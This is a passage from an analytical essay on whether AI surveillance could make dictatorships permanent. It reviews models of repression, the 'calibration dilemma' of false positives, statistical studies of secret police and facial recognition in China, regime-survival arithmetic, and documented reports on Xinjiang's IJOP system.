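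This produces surprises because a small change in one person's private feelings can turn a stable dictatorship into a revolution. Suppose that in a society of ten people, Anna will protest whatever anyone else does. Ben and Clara will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth person needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Anna protests alone and nothing happens. But if a bad week lowers Ben's threshold from two to one, he joins Anna, then Clara joins them, and the rest follow one by one until all ten are protesting.

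Surveillance can interrupt this sequence at the start. If the police find Anna early, nobody sees her protest, and if everyone expects the police to identify protesters, everyone's threshold for joining rises. But the fear of being identified also hides how close the country is to revolt. In the example, the government sees one protester and nine citizens who seem loyal until the day of the uprising. Surveillance of this kind may make revolts rarer without making them easier to predict.

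The fall of the Stasi shows that a very large secret police force can still fail once great numbers of people stop being afraid at the same time. Citizens occupied its office in Erfurt in December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters the following month. This does not prove that its officers were unaware of how the public felt, since the Soviet Union's unwillingness to send troops also weakened the regime.

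### What a feared ruler cannot learn

The economist Ronald Wintrobe observed that a dictator cannot tell whether people praise him because they mean it or because they have to, and he cannot find out by threatening or paying them. The more he represses them, the less he can learn from their praise. He may spend heavily on suppressing people who were never going to rebel, or overlook a large opposition until it is too late to stop it.

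Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, think digital technology may solve Wintrobe's problem for rulers. Listening to a whole country's telephone calls used to be prohibitively expensive, so a government had to choose between letting people talk and knowing what they said. Now that messages can be searched, it can let citizens complain, learn from the complaints, and delete only the posts that might help people gather. Dragu and Lupu point to research suggesting that China's Communist Party does this, and they say it may have overcome the problem "at least for a time".

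In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the political scientist Eddie Yang describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which people who fear punishment stop writing what they think, leaving less useful information for training AI. Using an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship, Yang shows that AI censors less accurately where there has already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy falls most in a crisis, when people suddenly reveal their real views, and adding more data does not easily fix this.

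Yang's experiment concerns software that decides which posts to censor, an easier task than finding secret organisers. A large language model trained on foreign books and websites can already recognise dissent, so it may depend less on local examples than censorship software trained mainly on local posts. But it still cannot detect opinions that nobody has expressed. AI gives a ruler better information about people who speak freely, but only while they believe it is safe to do so.

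### Agents who may refuse

A ruler also has to worry about the people who carry out his repression. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, begins with David Hume's remark that an emperor might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Soldiers strong enough to crush an uprising are also strong enough to replace the ruler. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes how some officials have room to defy orders because they know better than their superiors which protests their usual tactics cannot control.

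In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model the relationship between a ruler and the agency that stops opponents from organising. The ruler cannot fully control the agency, so it can serve itself in two ways. It can use political influence to take a larger share of the benefits of power, which leaves less for the ruler, or it can enrich itself through corruption that takes nothing directly from him. In the model, both do better, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, when political influence is the agency's only option than when it can choose between the two. Corruption harms the ruler because it distorts the incentives of the people who are supposed to detect threats.

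A large security budget can overstate a government's ability to repress. In the model in *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024), when corruption and similar problems grow worse, a government may spend more on security while becoming less able to repress.

AI could ease some of these problems. In the essay mentioned earlier, Dario Amodei warns that it could remove the limits on repression set by the scruples of the people who carry it out. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts says that a government that uses software to analyse information relies less on officials whose interests differ from its own. But she expects citizens to learn how the system works and adapt, as they have with online censorship. Her colleague Jennifer Pan adds that AI produces vast amounts of new text, so nobody knows whether sorting through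 it all will become easier or harder.

A ruler who replaces analysts with software still needs officers to make arrests. If the software records every search and decision, officers may have fewer chances to take bribes, which in Dragu and Przeworski's model would help the ruler. But whoever runs the system can see everyone's secrets, including those of the ruler and his generals. If he replaced 100,000 informers with 500 engineers, he would have fewer people to fear, but each of them could do him more harm.

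### Stopping opposition before it forms

New technology helps dissidents too, because they can use it to find each other. Dragu and Lupu ask which effect is stronger. In their model, a government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can organise. At the same time, an opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into mobilising people. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the group at the outset, and G(p) is the chance that the group brings the government down if it has not been stopped. The government therefore falls with probability

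[1 − S(r)] × G(p).

Each side wants to win, but its efforts use up resources. Better technology, t, makes both repression and organising easier. Dragu and Lupu look for the equilibrium, the pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

They find that better technology always leads the government to repress more. Repression has become cheaper, and the government also expects a more capable opposition. The opposition faces conflicting incentives, since organising is easier but also more likely to be futile. In a simple version with S(r) = r, G(p) = p and costs of r²/2t and p²/2t, the equilibrium is r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²), which gives the following values:

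| Technology, t | Government's effort, r | Opposition's effort, p | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 18% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.7% |

Progress makes the government more likely to fall until t reaches about 0.58. Beyond that point the government becomes less likely to fall, although the opposition keeps trying harder until t reaches 1. This could reconcile the hopes people had for social media during the Arab Spring with the later fear of digital dictatorship. But t has no units, so nobody can measure where a real country stands.

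Some technologies help only the government or only its opponents. Dragu and Lupu suggest that facial recognition may help only the government, since protest movements have little use for it. If progress makes only repression easier, the government's risk of falling declines from the start. If it makes only organising easier, the government is worse off but still represses more in response. A government has the best prospects when it can admit the first kind of technology and block the second.

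Preventing protests may also look like progress on human rights, because the government then has no need to shoot protesters. An MIT economist told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that autocracies with better technology might come to look less violent for this reason (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024).

The model supports the second premise, but it does not show that a dictatorship could be permanent. It describes a single contest and leaves out foreign wars and succession. If the contest took place every year at t = 5, the government would still fall after about 135 years on average. The model also treats the government as a single actor and assumes that more repression always makes it harder for opponents to organise. That last assumption is doubtful if the police often arrest the wrong people.

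### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by the political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian (2026), points out that a system for predicting who is dangerous produces probabilities, so someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people (false positives), and raising it has the opposite effect. The paper calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that neither more data nor better engineering will remove it. The dilemma is especially severe because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the figures.

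The rarity of threats matters more than most people expect. Suppose that in a country of 1.4 billion, one person in 10,000 is an organiser, which makes 140,000 organisers. A detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It finds 138,600 organisers, but it also flags about 14 million harmless people. Of the 14.1 million people on the list, fewer than 1 per cent are organisers. In general, if a fraction b of the population are organisers, and the detector catches a fraction s of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of flagged people who really are organisers is

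bs / [bs + (1 − b)f].

When the base rate b is tiny, the false positive rate f has to be tiny too. If f falls to 0.01 per cent and the system still catches 99 per cent of organisers, the list includes about 140,000 harmless people, and roughly half of those flagged are organisers.

That improvement requires a better detector. With the original one, the government can only raise the threshold, meaning the suspicion score at which the detector flags someone. Suppose that the scores of organisers and of other people follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until the detector flags only 0.01 per cent of harmless people would cut the share of organisers it catches from 99 to about 82 per cent. The number who escape would rise from 1,400 to about 24,500.

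Harmless people may become a threat after the police treat them as enemies. In the interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos told Gultasli that a system might identify 100 genuine threats along with 100,000 people who pose none, some of whom would then turn against the regime. In the example above, if 1 per cent of the 14 million wrongly flagged people became organisers, there would be 140,000 new organisers, almost as many as the police had caught.

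Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two kinds of error, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". A regime tightens control around a sensitive event, provokes a backlash, loosens control, and tightens it again when new opponents appear. Their example is China, which abandoned its strict pandemic controls after the protests of late 2022. But those controls were a public health policy, and the government did not set them by predicting who was a dissident. In another of their cases, officials falsely marked people as infected to keep them from protesting over a banking scandal in Henan. That was deliberate abuse, which a perfectly accurate system would not have prevented. Both cases show that excessive control can provoke anger, but they are weak evidence that prediction errors drive the cycle.

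The claim about officials has a clearer mechanism. Local leaders in China want to report stability to Beijing, so they play down signs of unrest, and the AI systems are then trained on the distorted reports. A central government might avoid this problem by reading citizens' messages directly, but it would still depend on local police to check its suspicions.

### Checking the suspects again

A government could narrow its first list before arresting anyone by having an AI system study each of the 14.1 million suspects in more depth. Reading a million tokens about each of them, the most that DeepSeek's V4-Flash can take in at once, would cost about $2.1 million at $0.15 per million tokens. If this second check also caught 99 per cent of organisers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other people, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about half of the remaining suspects would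 be organisers. A third check, equally accurate and independent, would raise that share to 99 per cent, and the three together would miss only about 4,200 organisers.

This is a serious objection to the dilemma. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that there will always be a threshold and some errors, but the errors could become too few to matter politically. Also, suspects who never learn that anyone checked them have no new reason to rebel.

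The calculation is wrong if the checks all make the same mistakes. A journalist who interviews dissidents, or a cousin who lends one of them a car, may look guilty to every system that reads their messages. If every check flags half of the 14 million false positives for reasons like these, about 7 million harmless people stay on the list, and only 2 per cent of those flagged are organisers, however many times the software is run. Better results would require new evidence, such as an interview or a home search. Sending two officers to spend a day on each of the original 14.1 million suspects would occupy about 130,000 officers for a year.

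The government would also have trouble finding out how accurate its system was. If the police detain a woman because the software predicts that she will organise a strike, nobody learns whether she would have done it, so the government loses the evidence it needs to improve the predictions. In a fast-moving crisis there may be no time for further checks, and Yang's evidence suggests that this is also when AI trained under censorship performs worst.

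### Rulers who accept punishing innocents

Some regimes do not care about false positives. At the height of Stalin's terror, the Soviet secret police had about one officer for every 5,800 inhabitants, far fewer per head than the Stasi. It punished enormous numbers of harmless people, and no popular revolt overthrew Stalin.

Anastasopoulos answers that authoritarian rule depends on people believing they will be left alone if they comply. But in the example, complying is still much safer, because someone who organises has a 99 per cent chance of being caught, while someone who stays quiet has a 1 per cent chance of being punished by mistake. His answer is stronger when the mistakes fall mainly on one group. If a detector wrongly flags 40 per cent of people in one region or religious minority, staying quiet protects them much less, and they have more reason to help each other resist.

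A ruler who relies on people must also consider what the rest of the population sees. If each of 14 million wrongly accused people has ten close friends and relatives, up to 140 million others may know someone whom the state punished for nothing, and some of them will be soldiers and police officers. Shadmehr and Boleslavsky model a bystander who sees a government repress a group of activists and must decide whether to join their protest without knowing whether their goals would benefit the public. When everyone knows that most of the people on the government's list are harmless, an arrest no longer persuades bystanders that the victim deserved it.

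Ignoring innocent victims therefore fails as a strategy when they are concentrated in one group, or when the ruler needs the people who sympathise with them. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and workers would have less to fear from those sympathisers, so the calibration dilemma would constrain him less.

### Fear without accuracy

Surveillance might control a population even if it rarely identified the right people. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary of Anastasopoulos and Lian's research, describes a "panopticon bluff", in which citizens censor themselves because they believe that the government's AI sees everything. The government then hardly has to punish anyone.

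People can test a ruler's bluff about how much the system detects by breaking a rule and seeing whether they are punished. Suppose a man thinks the system is equally likely to catch 99 per cent of forbidden messages or only 10 per cent. He sends one and nothing happens. If he is sure that punishment would have followed quickly, he should now think there is only about a 1 per cent chance that he faces the more powerful system. Friends can learn the system's limits by comparing such experiences, and so can people who discover that a mask or a coded phrase defeats it.

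A clever government would make it harder for people to test whether its surveillance works. It could wait months before punishing anyone, so that people who weren't punished immediately couldn't conclude they had escaped detection, or it could keep its methods secret and publicise a few arrests. Since each person would have to risk prison to test the system, the bluff might last a long time and, in Kuran's terms, keep everyone's threshold high. But it would do so by making people hide their opinions, which leaves the ruler with Wintrobe's problem of not knowing how many of his subjects had stopped believing him until they acted together. To keep the threat credible, he would have to go on punishing some people in public, which would require either a detector good enough to find real opponents or officers willing to arrest innocent people.

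## Statistical studies of surveillance, protest and regime survival

In theory, close surveillance could prevent revolts or only hide them until they break out. Past dictatorships offer some evidence, because they differed greatly in how heavily they spied on their subjects and how long they lasted. But the main studies of surveillance measure protest, while the argument about permanent dictatorship concerns regime survival. A government can survive many protests or fall without any, so findings about protest don't directly show whether surveillance keeps regimes in power.

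### How long autocracies last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as continuing as long as its leaders come from the same group under the same basic rules. Iran, for example, has had two autocratic regimes since 1925: the monarchy that fell in 1979 and the clerical government that replaced it.

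The median regime lasted 14 years. Monarchies were the most durable, with about a 2 per cent chance of falling in any year. Military regimes, in which other officers can restrain the leader, had about a 13 per cent chance. Few of the 280 regimes were totalitarian in Caplan's sense, so these figures may be a poor guide to the kind of dictatorship he fears.

Dictatorship can also look fragile or durable depending on whether one counts individual dictators, regimes or unbroken periods without democracy. Individual dictators held office for about seven years on average before someone ousted them. The median unbroken period without democracy is much longer, at 23 or 28 years depending on the dataset, because one dictatorship often replaces another. The figure for regimes is the most relevant to the claim about permanence, since lock-in requires the same rulers, or successors who share their aims,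 to stay in control. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so a country could spend 300 years under dictators without any of them having permanent power.

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, cover a much longer period, from 1789 to 2016, and more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. They treat smaller changes of the rules as the end of a regime. In the countries and years that both datasets cover, they count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy. They divide the Shah's Iran, for instance, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953. The median of 14 years therefore depends partly on what counts as the same regime, and a stricter definition would shorten it.

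Djuve and colleagues report that, over the longer record, regimes most often break down through coups and through transformations guided by the people in power. Neither requires mass protest, so both would remain possible even if AI prevented every popular uprising.

### Secret police and protest

Until recently, the nearest thing to mass surveillance was a large secret police force. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) compiled a list of such forces and compared it with levels of anti-government protest in 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010. They measured protest on a scale that combines eight existing datasets, compared each country with itself over time, and adjusted for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War.

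Having a secret police force was associated with a drop of 0.27 on the protest scale. That is larger than South Africa's fall in protest after its first multiparty elections in 1994, when a mass movement had just achieved its aim. The result barely changed when Choulis and colleagues adjusted for income, population, economic growth, civil conflict and attempted coups.

The link between secret police and reduced protest is still only a correlation. A ruler who sets up a secret police force may ban opposition parties in the same year, and the ban could be what reduces protest. The estimate was also less certain when the study compared only years under the same regime. The result is hard to apply to AI because the study counts a force as secret police only if it both gathers intelligence and uses violent methods such as arbitrary arrest or torture. The comparison therefore can't show how much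 of the drop in protest came from surveillance rather than violence.

Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, reached a very different conclusion about Communist Poland. They studied Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, where archives list the secret police officers in each of 297 municipalities between 1945 and 1989. They counted 276 protests by the Solidarity trade union from 1980 to 1986. To measure quieter resistance, they used records of output on working Saturdays, which the government imposed but called voluntary. They took low output as a sign of shirking, which they call sabotage.

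Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.16 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. (A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies.) Dissidents' testimonies suggest that spying increased protest because it angered people and gave them a reason to prove they were not informers. One man suspected of informing responded with a public hunger strike.

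An obvious objection is that the police may have sent officers to places where they expected trouble. Hager and Krakowski tried to address this by using differences in where corruptible priests served. In the early years of Communist rule, the secret police pressured some Catholic priests into spying on their parishioners and recruiting other informers. The Church decided where priests served, mostly to fill vacancies, and did not want to help the police. If chance determined which towns had priests the police could corrupt, it also determined where the resulting extra surveillance occurred. Comparing towns on this basis, they found that each additional officer increased protest by 0.154 standard deviations.

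Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected that estimate because they had adjusted for other differences between towns, such as wealth, in only one of the two stages of the calculation. Adjusting in both stages reduced the estimated effect on protest to 0.038, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.14, so the true effect could be a small decrease, nothing, or a moderate increase. The reduction in sabotage remained after the correction.

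The two researchers point out that the corrected analysis covers only 216 municipalities and that their other tests still link surveillance to protest. But those tests are more vulnerable to the objection about where the police sent their officers. Poland therefore provides only weak evidence that surveillance provokes protest, and no good evidence that it deterred Poles from protesting.

The Polish and international results can both be right. Choulis and colleagues compare countries with and without a secret police force, while Hager and Krakowski compare towns within a country that had one throughout. The existence of a feared agency might discourage protest nationally even if seeing its officers makes people in a particular town angrier.

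A related study by Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch looked at trust instead of protest and found, according to Hager and Krakowski, that Stasi surveillance reduced East Germans' trust in one another. This could plausibly hinder opposition, since people who plan an illegal protest have to trust each other. But the East German and Polish governments lost power within months of each other, and any effect their informers had on trust or local protest seems to have mattered less than the loss of Soviet support.

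The political scientist Xu Xu's 2021 study of China suggests that digital surveillance leads to more political imprisonment, and work by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright links it to other violations of people's physical safety. These findings fit the idea that a ruler who knows who his opponents are can arrest them instead of buying off the wider public, and they count against the hope that better-informed dictatorships will be gentler. Neither finding shows how much longer such governments last.

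### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases in turn help the companies that make the technology.

They took reports of unrest from a project that extracts events from news stories around the world, and found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The others included demands, such as for aid or a change of leadership, and threats, such as to boycott. They then searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and picked out those made by the police and other security agencies.

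When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

This pattern makes it hard to find out whether the technology works, because if troubled places buy the most AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can trigger unrest but which neither the police nor the protesters control. They fed 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and wind, into a statistical procedure that selects the best predictors. Weather predicted little on its own, but it mattered on days when unrest was already occurring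 elsewhere in China, presumably because people then had something to protest about and a storm could keep them at home. The procedure combined the weather and the unrest elsewhere into a single measure of how conducive conditions were to unrest in each place and quarter.

The test is whether conducive weather produces less unrest in prefectures whose police already have more AI. In simplified form, the equation is

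U = b₁A + b₂W + b₃(A × W) + other factors,

where U is unrest, A is the amount of AI the police had bought by the previous quarter, and W is how conducive the weather is, all in standard deviations. The other factors include lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affect the whole country.

In the first version of the estimates, b₂ is 0.918 and b₃ is −0.227. When the weather becomes one standard deviation more conducive to unrest, unrest rises by about 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and by about 0.69 in one with a standard deviation more AI. The additional AI therefore reduces the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where the police had bought both AI and cameras, while cameras without AI made no reliable difference.

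Beraja says in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the result suggests the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". Several checks support this interpretation. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security agencies had no reliable effect on unrest, so differences in local wealth or governance probably don't explain the result. Past unrest did not have the same dampening effect as police AI, and adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the estimate.

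The evidence is only moderately strong, though. Beraja and colleagues ran four versions of the main test, which adjust for different local conditions. In two of them, the result meets the usual threshold for statistical significance, which allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. In the other two, it meets only a looser 10 per cent threshold.

The weather test supports the claim that AI makes unrest less likely to flare up when conditions favour it, but not the claim that AI reduced unrest by a quarter. The remaining number in the equation, b₁, is −0.008, which means that in average weather an extra standard deviation of AI went with almost no change in unrest. In weather unfavourable to protest, the equation predicts more unrest in places with more AI, although the researchers cannot distinguish that increase from zero. Troubled places buy more AI, so AI may have reduced unrest even though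 b₁ is close to zero.

The news reports are another source of doubt, because China controls its media and surveillance could make witnesses afraid to speak to reporters. Unrest could then continue while the number of reported events fell. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have not generally censored news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This reply is reasonable, but it addresses censorship more than witnesses' fear of speaking. A comparison between prefectures could also count unrest as prevented when people had only moved it to a neighbouring area with fewer cameras.

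The study is about facial recognition and its data end in 2020, so its results are a poor basis for estimating the effect of language models that can read a whole population's messages. Such models might be much more effective at stopping people from organising, or they might fail in ways that facial recognition does not.

### When repression pays for innovation

The second half of *AI-tocracy* reports that a firm that won its first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. Such firms were also more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another part of government in a prefecture with similar unrest.

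One explanation is that police contracts give companies access to enormous amounts of data, which they can also use to develop products for shops and banks. The researchers found no sign that the contracts harmed rival firms. They conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, because unrest leads to purchases, which lead to better software, which helps to suppress the next round of unrest.

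Repression seems to have funded innovation in this industry, which bears on one of Caplan's reasons for thinking totalitarian regimes are fragile, that closed societies fall behind in technology. But the study covers a single field, and it counts registered products and major upgrades, few of which are likely to be important inventions. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether facial recognition drew talent and money away from other research. They also estimate each link of the cycle separately, so nobody knows whether the whole cycle is speeding up or already slowing down. They say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, at least so far.

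### From fewer protests to a thousand years

Even if all these results are correct, they are far from showing that a dictatorship could be permanent. If a regime's annual hazard rate, h, stays constant, its chance of lasting T years is roughly e^(−hT). A regime with a hazard rate of 1 in 70 lasts 70 years on average, about as long as the Soviet Union did, and has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of lasting 1,000 years.

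| Yearly risk of falling | Example | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Regimes with a median life of 14 years | 0.7% | Practically none |
| 2% | Monarchies since 1946 | 14% | 1 in 485 million |
| 1.4% | A risk of 1 in 70 | 24% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1.1% | The same risk, cut by a quarter | 34% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.7% | The same risk, cut by half | 49% | 1 in 1,300 |
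| 0.07% | Even odds of a millennium | 93% | 1 in 2 |

The fourth and fifth rows are based on the very generous assumption that AI reduces the total risk of collapse by the same proportion as it reduced the effect of weather on unrest in China. Cutting the risk in half would raise the regime's chance of lasting a century from 24 to 49 per cent, but the regime would still almost certainly fall within 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 per cent, roughly a twentieth of 1 in 70. *AGI and Lock-in* is concerned with much longer periods, of millions of years.

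The assumption is generous because no one knows how much a fall in protests lowers the risk of collapse. The same government ruled every prefecture throughout the Chinese study, so the data can't show whether AI affects regime survival. They cover thousands of episodes of unrest, none of which brought the government down. Most local unrest is about local grievances. Regimes usually fall to something much rarer, such as a nationwide revolt or a split in the army, and a technology that is good at preventing local unrest may be useless against these threats.

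Fewer protests could even be a bad sign for the regime if people are hiding their anger out of fear, as Kuran described. Protest counts can't show whether people are content, frightened or waiting for a chance to act.

Choulis and colleagues are more confident that the effect on protest extends to regime survival. They argue that secret police can help autocracies last because popular uprisings and elections cause most regime changes in autocracies. This is hard to reconcile with Djuve and colleagues' finding that coups and guided transformations are the most common causes, though their study also covers democracies and goes back to 1789. If uprisings do cause a large share of collapses, surveillance could considerably lengthen the life of a typical regime. But it could reduce the total risk twentyfold only if uprisings and elections accounted for at least 95 per cent of that risk and surveillance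 eliminated them completely.

Researchers could in principle measure regime survival directly instead of studying protest, but they would need a very large amount of data. If they observe n years of rule without a collapse, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk of collapse is below roughly 3/n. To show that the risk is below 0.07 per cent, they would need about 4,300 years of rule without a collapse, for example 43 dictatorships with the same surveillance technology that all survived for a century. The dataset of Geddes and colleagues, which covers every autocracy in the larger countries over 65 years, contains 4,587 years of rule. The Chinese study covers seven years, which on its own is enough to rule out only a yearly risk above about 35 per cent.

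### Why the hazard may not be constant

The table is based on the assumption that every regime of a given kind faces the same risk every year, which could be badly wrong. One reason is that regimes differ. Imagine 100 dictatorships, of which 99 have a 5 per cent chance of falling each year and one has a 0.05 per cent chance. The sturdy one has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But the average risk across all 100 is about 5 per cent, and anyone who applied that average to every regime in every year would conclude that none had a realistic chance of lasting that long. Most of the fragile regimes fall early, so after a century a surviving regime is more likely than not to be the sturdy one.

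The historical averages therefore can't rule out a rare, extremely durable kind of dictatorship. Such a regime would also be hard to recognise. Over the 65 years that Geddes and colleagues cover, even a regime with a 1 per cent yearly risk would have a slightly better than even chance of surviving, so its record would often match that of a regime with a risk twenty times lower. A single regime may also become safer as it ages, which is the gradual route to permanence that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. For both reasons, the 1 in 1.6 million figure should be read as a warning against extrapolating from modest effects, not as an estimate of how likely permanent dictatorship is.

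The error can also run the other way, because the risk of breakdown changes over time. Djuve and colleagues find that regime breakdowns have risen and fallen in cycles since 1789, and were especially frequent from the First World War until a few years after the Cold War. Regimes were more likely to collapse in poor countries and in those with slow or negative growth. A government that looks secure during a long boom may be much less secure in a depression or a war.

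Suppose a regime faces no risk in ordinary years, but once a century it meets a crisis that it has a 50% chance of surviving. It would look invulnerable for decades at a time, but its chance of surviving ten such crises would be about 1 in 1,000. Surveillance would improve those odds only if it worked during the crises, and the Chinese data come from years when the central government was never close to falling.

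## Reports from places where AI surveillance is in use

Several governments already use AI surveillance on large populations, and journalists, human rights groups and courts have examined some of the systems closely. Their findings bear on the first two premises, that software can pick out the people a government has reason to fear and that watching people stops them from organising.

### Xinjiang

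The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in Xinjiang, a region in the far west of China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the phone app that connects officials to the system. Officials use the app to record details about people, down to their height in centimetres and the colour of their car. The system combines these with data on electricity use, visits to petrol stations, and the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles. It alerts officials to anything it treats as irregular, such as unusually high electricity use or a trip outside the home district without police permission. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

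Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had a Berlin security company analyze its code. The code showed what the app directed officers to look for, but without a password they couldn't see what happened to the people it flagged. Some of that information is in a leaked document, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). It covers one week in June 2017, when the system flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures.

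| What officials did | People | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminals | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Officials were supposed to verify each name before acting. They sent about 87 per cent of those listed to a camp or jail, not counting people they couldn't detain. In theory, an independent second check can remove most of the false positives from a list of suspects, but the check in Xinjiang removed very few people.

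A second leak suggests that most of those detained were harmless. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about one in ten, but accused none of them of committing, inciting or planning violence. Most people in that group were merely related to somebody under suspicion. Others on the list had studied the Quran without permission, travelled to Turkey or repeatedly switched off their phones. The system flagged one woman because of four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

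An official who had worked with the system explained why the checks failed. Each area had an arrest quota, so he and his colleagues arrested drunkards, lazy people and quarrelling neighbours and accused them of extremism. Later they grew tired of the constant alerts and stopped investigating. When the system lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields and recorded that all was well as soon as he said yes. The app scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks, but these officials had learned to meet its requirements without investigating.

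*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) adds testimony from engineers and former police. Superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie". But engineers at Landasoft, which supplied software for the system, had to rush out a fix for a bug that had classed hundreds of people as high-risk, and an officer who checked camera identifications against people's identity cards found frequent mistakes. The system flagged a young policeman who had sent many people to camps. It also flagged a pharmacist for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss assumed this was an error until he looked her up and saw her name, and she was sent to a camp.

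The Chinese government called the leaked bulletin "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). This denial is hard to believe because separate leaks agree with each other and with the accounts of people who worked in the system. Associated Press reporters also checked Landasoft's emails against phone numbers and Chinese corporate records.

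*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and targeting systems in different countries. It reports that Xinjiang's cameras use advanced image recognition, including software that tries to detect Uyghur faces, but that detention decisions followed simple rules. AI helped to collect the data, but the system largely lacked the ability to pick out the few dangerous people among millions.

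The system still needed a lot of human labour. Kang reports that the authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers to knock on doors and collect information, and set up more than 7,000 police outposts. The new recruits alone made up about one officer for every 130 Turkic Muslims, or one for every 250 inhabitants of the region. By comparison, the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 East Germans.

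Human Rights Watch's *China: Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) found that police in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times in nine months. They were looking for any of 50,000 files they considered violent or terrorist. China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation* reports that police found matching files on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860. Storing the Quran could trigger an interrogation, so the share of owners who were a danger to the state must have been even smaller.

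Xinjiang is weak evidence on whether accurate surveillance stops opposition, because the authorities also put around a million people in camps and prisons. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher in Urumqi, told Kang that attendance at her housing compound's compulsory flag-raising fell from 400 to just over 100 as police took her neighbours away. A government willing to detain people on that scale can break up almost any movement without knowing who its organisers are. Few soldiers and police belonged to the same minorities as the victims, so the Chinese government also had little to fear from sympathisers among them.

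### A family of petitioners

Elsewhere in China, police keep lists of "key persons" whose movements they restrict. Kang reports on the Yangs, farmers in the eastern province of Jiangsu who have spent 16 years protesting against the seizure of their land. The government receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, calls and messages, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. In the past few years they have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times, and masked men have usually caught them, often before they left.

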